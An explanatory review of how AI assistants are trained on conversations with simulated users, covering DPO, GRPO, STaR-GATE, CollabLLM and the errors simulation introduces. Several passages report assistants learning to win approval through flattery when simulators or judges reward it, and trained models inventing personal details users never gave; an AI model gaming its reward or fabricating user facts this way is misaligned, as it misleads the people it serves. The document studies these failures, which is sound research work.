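# Training AI assistants on conversations with simulated users, and the errors that simulation introduces

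## How simulated users produce training data, and where errors enter

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) that its developers have trained further to answer requests well. Some of this further training uses conversations, and developers increasingly use a second language model to play the user. This simulated user writes the messages that a person would otherwise have typed, and in some systems it also rates the assistant's replies.

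The most common kind of simulated user is the role-playing simulator, or roleplayer, a general chat model instructed to act as a person. A fine-tuned simulator has had extra training on messages that people wrote. In both cases, the assistant adapts to the simulator and carries what it learns into conversations with people. If the simulator differs from people in a way that affects the training, the assistant can develop a habit as a result.

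### Why single replies are not enough

In much assistant training, an annotator reads a conversation up to some point, compares two or more candidate replies and marks the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe how this affects ambiguous requests, such as one about "football", which means different sports in different countries. One candidate reply assumes a sport and answers, while another asks which sport the person has in mind. The annotator tends to prefer the complete answer, although it is useless to everybody who meant the other sport. The benefit of asking appears only two turns later, in a part of the conversation the annotator never sees. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that this is why chat models so often presume instead of asking. They label a reply only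 after the conversation has continued for another exchange.

A single reply also doesn't show most of what makes someone good to talk to, such as keeping track of a constraint from ten minutes ago or noticing that the other person has changed their mind.

Recorded conversations are of limited use for training an assistant because training needs a user who responds to what the assistant says. In a recording, the user's messages respond to the assistant used at the time. If the assistant in training gives a different second reply, the user's recorded third message is not a response to it. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues made this argument long before large language models, in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management* (2006). They argued that a system that learns from a fixed set of conversations cannot try strategies that are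 missing from it, and that the best strategy may not be among those recorded.

People can hold these conversations, but they are slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 paid workers held 909 conversations with assistants, at more than 20 minutes each, for about 10,000 US dollars, or roughly 11 dollars a conversation. The simulators in the study cost less than 3% as much. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high score, can use tens of thousands of conversations in one run. At 11 dollars each, a run of 60,000 would cost 660,000 dollars, and developers seldom get a run right the first time. Simulation is also safer, because a half-trained model cannot harm a simulated person.

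### One conversation, from hidden goal to reward

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on small models, starts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A language model summarises what the person in each conversation was trying to get done. The simulated user receives this summary as its goal, which is hidden from the assistant. In one version, the simulated user also receives a persona, a description of the person to play, drawn at random from a pool. One persona is an impatient person who expects quick answers.

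Suppose the goal is to shorten a letter to a landlord while keeping the request for a repair date. The simulator opens by pasting in the letter and asking for a shorter version. The assistant sees only that message, so it cuts the letter by half and removes the request for a date. The simulator, which has the goal in its instructions, complains that the request is missing, and the assistant tries again. The conversation continues until the simulator produces an end marker or each side has had five turns, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. The full record is called a trajectory.

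Then two other models, the LLM judges, each receive the trajectory and the hidden goal and score the trajectory with a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores, with no indication of which of the assistant's replies earned it.

The setup depends on withholding the goal from the assistant because, as Dou and colleagues note, an assistant with all of the user's information could finish the task without any conversation.

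### How a choice or a score changes the assistant

A training signal is either a choice between replies or a score. Preference learning uses choices. It trains a model to make better-rated outputs more likely than worse-rated ones, using preference pairs. Each pair contains two replies to the same context, with the better one marked.

To get from marks to mathematics, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one reply over the other:

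$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the winning reply, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $r$ is the hidden score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

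One could estimate $r$ with a separate model and then train the assistant to score highly on it, which was the usual recipe until Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. They showed that the score can be written in terms of the assistant's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on $x$. That term is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one subtracts. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, that needs no separate scoring model:

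$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(S), \qquad S = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant, with trainable weights $\theta$, gives reply $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the assistant closer to that copy. $S$ is positive when training has moved the assistant towards the winner and away from the loser, and the loss falls as $S$ grows.

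A wrong label can have a much larger effect on training than a right one. *RE-PO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable labels, gives the loss for both cases, and swapping the winner and loser only changes $S$ to $-S$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the gradient, whose strength on each pair is proportional to $1-\sigma(S)$. Suppose the assistant already ranks the better reply well ahead, with $S=3$ under the correct label. The strength is then 0.05 if the label is right and 0.95, about twenty times as much, if it is wrong. The strongest updates therefore come from labels that contradict what the assistant has already learned, whether those labels correct an error or introduce one.

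Scores call for a different method. Suh and colleagues use GRPO, group relative policy optimization ("policy" is what reinforcement-learning papers call the assistant). It runs a group of $G$ attempts from the same starting point, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives attempt $i$ an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The numerator is how far the reward is above or below the group's average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the assistant's words in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, four conversations with rewards 4, 6, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

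Because GRPO subtracts the average reward, errors that affect every conversation equally cancel out. If the judges score every conversation two points too high, the average also rises by two and the advantages don't change. Errors that affect only some conversations do change the advantages. Suppose the conversation with a true score of 4 contained a lot of flattery, and the judges gave it three extra points as a result. The rewards are now 7, 6, 6 and 8, and the advantages become roughly 0.3, −0.9, −0.9 and 1.5. Training now reinforces the worst of the four conversations and suppresses two better ones.

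### Writing, rating and judging

A simulated user can do two separate jobs. One is writing the user's turns, which determines the situations the assistant encounters. Suh and colleagues call the user the "transition function" of the conversation, the rule that determines what comes next after the assistant acts. If no simulated user ever acts impatient, the assistant gets no training in dealing with impatience, however good the scoring is.

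When the simulator also rates the assistant, its ratings determine which behaviour training reinforces. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that write each user message and evaluate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view. An LLM judge scores a reply or a complete trajectory without taking part in the conversation, often with access to the hidden goal, as in the landlord example.

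The judge and the simulated user are not completely separate, because the judge works from a transcript that includes the user's messages. If the simulated user warmly thanks the assistant for a wrong answer, those thanks may affect the judgment.

### Thirty years of simulated callers

Simulated users are much older than large language models. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed one for spoken dialogue systems, the telephone services that booked flights or found restaurants. It used a table of probabilities, estimated from recordings, for what a caller does after each kind of system prompt. Because it considered only the last prompt, the simulated caller might name New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination. Later designs gave the caller a goal. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP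 Dialogue System*, added an agenda, a stack of things the caller still has to say. A caller looking for a central bar that serves beer starts with those requirements on the stack. If the system offers a wine bar, the simulator adds a correction to the top of the stack, and the caller says it next ("No, beer please!"). Schatzmann's team trained a system on simulated calls alone, then tested it with 40 people, who found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues.

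By then researchers already knew the main weakness, that a strategy depends on the simulator used to train it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking strategies with three simulators, including the 1997 kind, then tested each strategy with the other simulators. The strategy from the 1997 simulator averaged 129.9 points with its own simulator, ahead of the best hand-written system at 108.2, but only 62.9 with a more sophisticated one. It had learned to repeat details back to the caller and wait, which worked only because the 1997 simulator nearly always replied. Strategies from the better simulators still did well with the 1997 one. All three strategies, though, opened by asking for every detail of the flight at once, since none of the simulators modelled a caller who is put off by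 four questions in a row. The experiment had no live callers, so it doesn't show how much worse any of the three would have done with people.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, tested six restaurant-booking systems with people, 100 for each system. One system succeeded in 98% of dialogues with its own simulator, but people gave it only 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that it solved their problem. The system that people scored highest, at 0.91, had succeeded in only 93% of its simulated dialogues. Yet volunteers who read the simulated dialogues had liked those from the first system's simulator best. That simulator kept to the most common kinds of conversation, so the system had little practice with users who asked whether there was anything else. Large language models later made simulators easier to build. Ni, Wang and colleagues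 (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, observe that a written instruction can now replace the large set of user data that simulators used to need. A language model playing the user has become the usual choice. It can talk about anything, which earlier simulators could not, but it may not behave like the people it stands for.

### Where the errors come in

Simulation noise is any difference between the simulated user's words or ratings and those of the people it represents. It can enter at five points in the process, from persona to reward.

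The most visible error is unrealistic wording. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play a student with a maths problem, and it wrote long, polite messages that spelled out all of its reasoning. They attributed this to the model having been trained to act as an assistant rather than a user. Real students wrote less, made grammar mistakes and did not use mathematical notation. An assistant trained on the simulated messages gets very little practice at interpreting half-finished sentences.

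Unrealistic behaviour is harder to spot, because each message may look fine on its own. Suh and colleagues point out that people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, while a roleplayer given the same situation tends to do much the same thing each time. The flight-booking callers of 2005 had this fault in an extreme form. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real users by putting 451 people in the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test of assistants that carry out tasks.

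A simulated user can also reveal information it should withhold, or invent information it was never given. Zhang and colleagues give their simulator the correct answer to a question so that it can respond sensibly when the assistant asks for clarification. The simulator may then state the answer outright, which makes even a pointless question look useful. To prevent this, they discard every simulated response that contains the answer word for word, though a broad hint could still get through. Invention happens when the assistant asks about something the persona does not cover, such as a food allergy, and the language model makes up a plausible reply. Any method that rewards questions put to a simulated user, as STaR-GATE does, is exposed to both errors.

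Simulation also loses information. A one-line summary of a goal leaves out most of what the person had in mind, and a five-turn limit cuts off the 9% of conversations that run longer. Dou and colleagues offer some evidence that fuller descriptions of users help. They gave their simulators profiles with more than 25 attributes, such as message length and how the person gives feedback. A model's ratings of the simulated conversations then agreed more closely with people's ratings of the same assistants. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. A single generic user also can't represent how much people differ. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

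Finally, the ratings may be biased. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators can agree with the assistant's errors, and that training can exploit this, making the assistant better at winning approval without improving at the task. This is probably the most dangerous of the five, because a faulty rating goes directly into the reward.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

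How much harm an error does depends less on its size than on whether it leans. Suppose that 70% of people prefer an honest reply to a flattering one. (The other 30% are not mistaken; they have a different preference.) Now let a simulator supply the labels, and let it get 20% of them backwards, purely at random. Of the 70% that should favour honesty, four fifths survive, which makes 56%. Of the 30% that should favour flattery, one fifth flip over, which adds 6%. So 62% of the labels still favour the honest reply. In general, if $p$ is the true share and $\varepsilon$ the rate of random flips, the observed share is

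$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the margin over one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, which here reduces it from 20 points to 12. The margin changes sign only if more than half of the labels are flipped. Detecting the smaller margin takes about three times as many labels in this case, but simulated labels are cheap. Someone who knows the flip rate can correct for the shrinkage, and some robust training losses are based on this idea.

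Now take a simulator that makes no random errors at all, but in 40% of cases picks the flattering reply whatever people would have said. In the other 60% it matches people perfectly. The share of labels in favour of honesty is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the majority has changed sides. The Bradley-Terry model, fitted to each set of labels, gives these score gaps between the honest and the flattering reply:

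| Source of the labels | Share favouring honesty | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | +0.85 |
| Simulator with 20% random flips | 62% | +0.49 |
| Simulator that picks flattery in 40% of cases | 42% | −0.32 |

With a hundred labels from the last simulator, a developer might still see a majority for honesty by luck, but with a million there is effectively no chance of that. The error is systematic, meaning that it pushes the labels in the same direction each time, so more data only makes the wrong answer more certain. The simulator's bias in this example was 40%, but anything above 29% would have reversed the majority. Where people themselves are split 52 to 48, a bias of 4% is enough.

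Real errors can mix these two types. Random flips are harmless in this sense only if they are equally common across all kinds of reply. If the simulator is unreliable mostly when replies are long, for example, its errors become biased. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it moves the assistant's behaviour towards whatever the simulator overrates, so the cases in which the simulator is wrong become more common as training goes on. Schatzmann and colleagues found a limit to what more data could do in their 2005 flight-booking experiment. Increasing the number of simulated dialogues used to train each strategy from 100,000 to 1,000,000 did not change the strategies.

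## Learning to ask clarifying questions from a role-played persona

Chat models tend to presume what users want instead of asking. To change this, *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on its own questions, with a simulated user answering them. The design is early and fairly simple, and several of its variants failed in instructive ways.

STaR-GATE combines two earlier methods. In STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a model repeatedly generates chains of reasoning and trains on the ones that led to correct answers. In GATE, generative active task elicitation, a model asks people open questions about what they want. In STaR-GATE, a model asks such questions and trains on the ones that turned out to be useful. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which questions were useful.

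### Three models and 110 invented people

The assistant in training is the Questioner, Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The simulated user is the Roleplayer, a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The Roleplayer is given a persona that is hidden from the Questioner, and it must reply as that person in fewer than three sentences, without doing the task itself. A third model, the Oracle (GPT-4), is given the persona and the request but not the conversation, and it writes the ideal answer for that person.

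The requests come from a public collection and cover everyday matters, such as which wine goes with steak or how to contact a congressman. Andukuri and colleagues took 550 of them and had GPT-4 write 110 personas. They paired each of 250 requests with each of 50 personas for one training set, did the same with another 250 requests and 50 personas for a second, and used the last 50 requests and 10 personas for testing. This gave 12,500 combinations in each training set and 500 in the test set, or 25,500 in total, each with its own ideal answer.

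The training data is based on only 100 personas, and they are odd. GPT-4 was instructed to create someone who "could serve as a character in a story with an interesting, complex plot". One persona, Reece, is a semi-retired criminal profiler for a secretive agency who writes crime novels and cooks Creole food. Another, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. She grew up on the Croatian coast, sails to relax, and exchanges letters with a stranger whose message she found in a bottle.

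### Choosing one conversation in ten

Suppose Zara's request is "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" The Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten separate conversations about it, each with one, two or three questions. The program sets the length, so the Questioner never decides when to stop asking. It then scores each conversation by how probable the Oracle's answer becomes once the conversation is known. Over all requests $t_i$ and personas $u_j$, the quantity to maximise is

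$$J = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\big]$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the Oracle's answer, $s_{ij}$ is a simulated conversation, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability under the Questioner before any training. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The Oracle's answer to Zara mentions her research, her remote location, her sailing and the letters. If she has brought up sailing in the conversation, the word "sailing" in the Oracle's answer becomes more probable, so the score rises.

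The method keeps only the best of the ten conversations. The current Questioner writes a final answer from it, and the base model is then fine-tuned on the selected questions and that answer. The other nine conversations are discarded, so there are no losing examples as in DPO. In the next iteration, the improved Questioner holds new conversations using the other training set, and fine-tuning starts again from the base model. Andukuri and colleagues ran three iterations.

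The Roleplayer's replies are part of each training text, but the loss skips them. With $w_k$ for the $k$-th word of the text, it can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k m_k \log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

where the mask $m_k$ is 1 for the Questioner's words and 0 for everything else. The Questioner reads what Zara said but gets no training in producing it. Without the mask, every selected conversation would also teach the model that a question about someone's profession is followed by "I've spent years studying astrophysics". An assistant with that habit might answer its own questions, in the polished voice of another chat model. Andukuri and colleagues call the masking critical, although they did not test a version without it. It also leaves one route for the Roleplayer's errors open, because the replies still determine which conversation wins.

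### What happened to Zara's interview

Before training, the model asked about the industry, the role and the company culture. The Roleplayer said the job was a research position in astrophysics, and the model gave ten pieces of advice, including dressing professionally and bringing copies of her résumé. After training, the model asked about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what attracted her to the organisation. The Roleplayer mentioned that she sometimes struggles to explain her ideas in non-technical language. The model's first suggestion was then to practise explaining complex concepts to a friend or relative.

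That is better advice, but nothing in Zara's persona describes such a struggle. The Roleplayer seems to have made it up when asked for a weakness. The Oracle wrote its ideal answer without seeing the conversation, so the selection step gives little credit for drawing out the detail that most improved the reply. A question about hobbies would probably have scored well, since the Oracle's answer mentions sailing. The Oracle was told to leave out irrelevant parts of the user's background, but still compared unexpected interview questions to the mysterious letters.

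### The 72% and what it measures

Andukuri and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on requests and personas not used in training. After two iterations, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer in 72% of cases. This figure is based on about 300 comparisons, so its standard error is less than three percentage points and chance does not explain the result.

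GPT-4 had to pick the answer "more aligned with the user's background and preferences", which is not necessarily the more helpful one. GPT-4 had also written the personas and the ideal answers, so the trained model might have won by imitating GPT-4's preferences. The win rate after one iteration was 65% with Llama 3 8B as Questioner, Roleplayer and Oracle, and 66% when GPT-4 replaced it as Oracle, which is evidence against that explanation.

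A control with random personas tested whether the questions brought out anything specific to the person. The Roleplayer answered the questions as somebody else, and the researchers measured how probable the original person's ideal answer became. That probability also rose over the iterations, but it stayed much lower than with the right persona. Some rise is expected because the personas overlap (Reece cooks, and so does June, who owns a bistro in Brooklyn). The gap between the two conditions is good evidence that the questions elicit personal information. However, the control measured only log probabilities, not win rates, so it doesn't show how much of the 72% win rate came from answers that merely sounded more personal.

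Better questions explain less of the win rate than the paper's title suggests. When the untrained model answered from the trained model's conversations, its answers beat those it wrote from its own conversations in only 57% of cases after two iterations of training, and in 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the untrained model not having learned to use such conversations. If so, much of the improvement came from learning to use the replies. They did not test the trained model's answers from the untrained model's conversations, which would have helped to separate asking good questions from using the replies.

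### Forgetting to answer, and inventing a python

The training data includes the model's own final answers so that the model learns to answer as well as ask. When Andukuri and colleagues trained a variant on the questions alone, its win rates fell with each iteration. When it was supposed to give its final advice, that model instead asked Zara how she planned to highlight her research experience, because its training had only shown it asking questions. Yet the log probability of the ideal answer was only slightly lower than with the full method. That log probability is calculated with the frozen base model and doesn't require the trained model to answer anything, so a developer who tracked only that metric would have missed the failure.

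Another variant trains on the Oracle's answers, which are supposed to be ideal. It produced slightly higher log probabilities than the full method, but its win rates first dropped and then settled at 50%, no better than no training. In Zara's case, the model addressed her as a writer and suggested that she rehearse with "your pet python, Nimbus", although she has no python.

The cause is a mismatch in what the two models know. The Oracle wrote from the full persona, while the Questioner has to produce the same text from a short conversation. A model trained on such pairs can at best learn the average over everybody who might have said these things:

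$$p(g \mid t, s) = \sum_u p(u \mid t, s)\, p_{\text{Oracle}}(g \mid t, u)$$

Even if Zara has mentioned only astrophysics, her Oracle answer refers to letters and sailing, and another persona's answer refers to a pet. A model trained on these examples learns to include vivid personal details that nobody has mentioned, so it invents them for new users and gets them wrong. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods in which a teacher model has extra information, describes the same problem in robotics, where researchers call it the imitation gap and have proved that it leads to poor behaviour. STaR-GATE's full method avoids the problem because the model that writes the training answers is given only the conversation.

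Recent work shows how easily hidden information gets into training text. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas, using examples that the same model generated with a hint in its prompt. Without precautions, every output referred to the hint. Structured instructions reduced this to 0–2%. Shrinking the hint to single keywords also stopped the leak, but it removed so much content that only about half of the quality criteria were met. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the share of training outputs that mentioned the hidden material grew during training, and a penalty lowered it only modestly. The model without access to the hints showed no meaningful increase, but the measurement relied on a list of words such as "secret" and "hint", so it would not have caught Nimbus.

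### A different Roleplayer, but still no people

Andukuri and colleagues also replaced the Roleplayer at test time. The win rate was 65% after two iterations with the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct playing the user, and peaked at 62% after one iteration with Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. They conclude that the method generalises beyond the Roleplayer used in training, but they list the drop in win rate as a limitation and recommend training with several Roleplayers.

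The first half of that conclusion holds in a narrow sense, since the trained model still beat the untrained one with either substitute. But its margin over the 50% expected from an uninformative comparison fell from 22 points to 15 and 12, a drop of between about a third and almost a half. The paper suggests that weaker Roleplayers give less useful replies, which may explain some of the drop. All three Roleplayers are also chat models with the same instructions, playing personas from the same source. They all answer a stranger's questions about weaknesses and childhood, and none stops out of boredom. No person took part, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the questions would go down with someone who just wants to know what to wear to an interview.

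In their work on ambiguous questions, Zhang and colleagues also guarded against habits that suit only one simulator by training with one simulated user, a small fine-tuned model, and evaluating with another, GPT-4. The assistant could still learn habits that suit simulators in general. Testing for those requires people, and Suh and colleagues later had 283 people compare assistants trained with different simulators.

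### Better targets, and a price for asking

Much of the work since then replaces the Oracle's complete answer with something easier to check. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues remove answers from a user profile one at a time and train a model to ask the questions that recover them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes facts from a question and keeps a list of them, which for one medical question includes the child's exact age and vital signs. A model scored against such a list gets no credit for guessing which hobby an Oracle would have mentioned.

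STaR-GATE also judges each conversation as a whole. If one of three questions was useful, training reinforces all three. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, make this criticism and score each question separately. They use a frozen model to compare the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's latest reply $u_k$:

$$\text{IG}_k = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history with } u_k) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{history without } u_k)$$

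If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A question scores zero if the reply leaves the probability unchanged. This measure is close to STaR-GATE's, but applied to one question at a time.

A second reward in the same system trains the model to decide when to ask, a decision STaR-GATE left to the program. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests after reinforcement learning, up from none before. Its answers also improved, from 0.58 to 0.80 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. However, it also asked about 26% of the clear requests. GPT-4o played the user throughout.

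Answering questions is a burden for real users but not for a Roleplayer. *STaR-GATE*'s training objective has no term for this burden, and *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) observes that most work of this kind overlooks both it and the variety of users. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on when and what to ask raised task success and shortened dialogues. CollabLLM (2025) scores a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation.

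*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant whose instructions state a penalty for each question and each word. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus these penalties. If a question is expected to add five points of accuracy, the assistant should ask when the penalty is 2 and guess when it is 20. After training, a model with 9 billion parameters asked in 55% of conversations when questions carried no penalty and in 18% when the penalty was 20. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, asked more often when the penalty was higher, rising from 24% to 50%.

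To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, Berant and colleagues also average the reward over all the meanings of a request before deciding whether asking or guessing was better. Otherwise, an assistant asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won would get full marks for assuming the men's team whenever the simulated user happened to mean the men. STaR-GATE's best-of-ten selection has no such safeguard. If the Roleplayer happens to reveal half its persona in reply to a vague question, that question goes into the training data.

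### When people answer the questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, ran a test with people, which STaR-GATE had not done. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details, and trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to recover them by questioning a simulated user who had the full description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it could ask none, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training had not simply made it better at guessing.

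Then 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs. They wrote a request, answered the model's questions for as long as they liked, and received an image generated from the model's final description. The trained model's questions raised the image's similarity to the photograph by an average of 0.016, on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.009 for the untrained model. Both gains were small, but people using the trained model gave fewer answers, 2.8 per round against 4.9, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. They also read and wrote more text, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer replies.

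This is the best evidence among these studies that questions learned from a simulated user can work on real people. But in this task the person can answer any question by looking at the photograph, whereas someone preparing for an interview may not know what they want. The researchers compared the assistant only with the untrained model and didn't ask participants whether they liked the result. The simulation also got people's patience wrong. The researchers built an impatient simulated user that stopped answering after a random number of questions, but training with it gave no clear advantage, even when the test user was also impatient. Real participants gave fewer answers to the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

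Clarifying questions can also make people check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and deliberately made two of every three answers violate a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions. They felt better understood and more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered. STaR-GATE's Roleplayer never reads the final answer, so its training cannot penalise a question that makes the user less careful.

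## Scoring a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation

STaR-GATE trains a model to ask a few questions and then answer once. Most work with an assistant is less orderly. Someone writing a blog post might ask for an outline, reject half of it, change the tone and then ask for a shorter ending. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is designed for conversations like this. A simulated user continues the conversation after each candidate reply, and the reply receives the score of the resulting conversation. The paper received an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

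### The expected score of the whole conversation

Let $t_{1:j}$ be the conversation up to and including the assistant's $j$-th reply $m_j$, and let $g$ be the user's hidden goal. The multiturn-aware reward of the reply is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $f$ is one possible continuation, $P$ is the probability of each continuation, and $R^*$ scores the conversation as a whole. Averaging over every continuation is impossible, so Wu and colleagues sample a small number for each reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user for a window of $w$ turns. They chose three continuations of two turns each.

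The conversation score has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{final answer in } t,\; y_g) - \min[\lambda\, n(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{judge}}(t)$$

The function $S$ measures task success by comparing the final answer with a reference $y_g$, for example the correct solution to a maths problem. The token penalty grows with $n(t)$, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user reads and writes. The last part is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was.

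The judge's scale has only three levels, so moving up one level adds at least a third of a point. The token penalty takes about 3,300 tokens to subtract that much for documents, where $\lambda$ is 0.0001, and about 670 for code and mathematics, where it is 0.0005. The judge's instructions give a top rating to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A question that raises the rating by one level therefore increases the total reward even if it adds several hundred tokens. The penalty does seem to have some effect, since *CollabSciReM* (2026) found that a general reward of this kind favours concise answers in conversations about science.

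One of the coding tasks shows how simulating later turns can change which reply scores higher. The user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply immediately provides a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks what the user wants. A judge rating only the helpfulness of the replies preferred the code. When the replies were scored on task success without simulating later turns, both received zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of two turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answers led to a correct function.

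### From ranked replies to preference pairs

For the offline version, GPT-4o plays the assistant and writes several candidate replies at each turn. The program estimates the reward of each, then marks a higher-scoring reply as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected to form a preference pair for DPO. It adds the chosen reply and the start of the simulated conversation that followed it, then repeats the process at the next turn. For documents, 500 conversations gave 2,303 turns. Even with two candidates per turn, scoring the replies takes about 27,600 simulated turns.

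Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these pairs. For the online version, they trained the offline model further on new pairs. The model wrote the candidate replies itself and the simulator continued the conversation from each one, so the pairs reflected the model's own tendencies instead of GPT-4o's. They also trained a model to imitate the chosen replies, then trained it further with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the reward directly.

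DPO uses only the ranking of the two replies in each pair, so a win by 0.02 produces the same label as a win by 0.8, although the narrower win may well be luck.

### Three futures are a small sample

Take an invented example. Reply A answers a request directly, and its three simulated futures score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Reply B asks a question, and its futures score 0.7, 0.1 and 0.7. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so B wins by 0.2. To see how far to trust this, one needs the variances of the two sets of scores, which are 0.01 and 0.12. The standard error of the difference is then

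$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{3} + \frac{0.12}{3}} \approx 0.21$$

The lead is about the same size as its standard error, so the pair may have the wrong label. On a rough normal approximation, with no prior reason to favour either reply, the chance that A is better is about one in six. Even that figure is not very reliable, because it is based on only three futures.

Scores for the coding pairs that Wu and colleagues generated also vary widely. Chosen replies averaged 0.494 with a standard deviation of 0.621, and rejected ones averaged 0.207 with a standard deviation of 0.763. These spreads mix sampling error with differences between easy and hard problems, so we can't tell from them how many labels are wrong. We can't tell from the gap between the averages either, because picking the higher of two noisy estimates creates a gap even when the replies are equally good. With as much noise as in the invented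 example, that gap would average about 0.17.

Simulating more futures per reply reduces this error. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) gives the standard result that the average of $M$ independent simulations is an unbiased estimate of the score within the window, with variance proportional to $1/M$. Using twelve futures per reply instead of three would reduce the standard error in the example from 0.21 to about 0.10, but would require four times as much simulation. It is debatable whether this is worthwhile, because wrong labels of this kind are most common when two replies are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then makes little difference.

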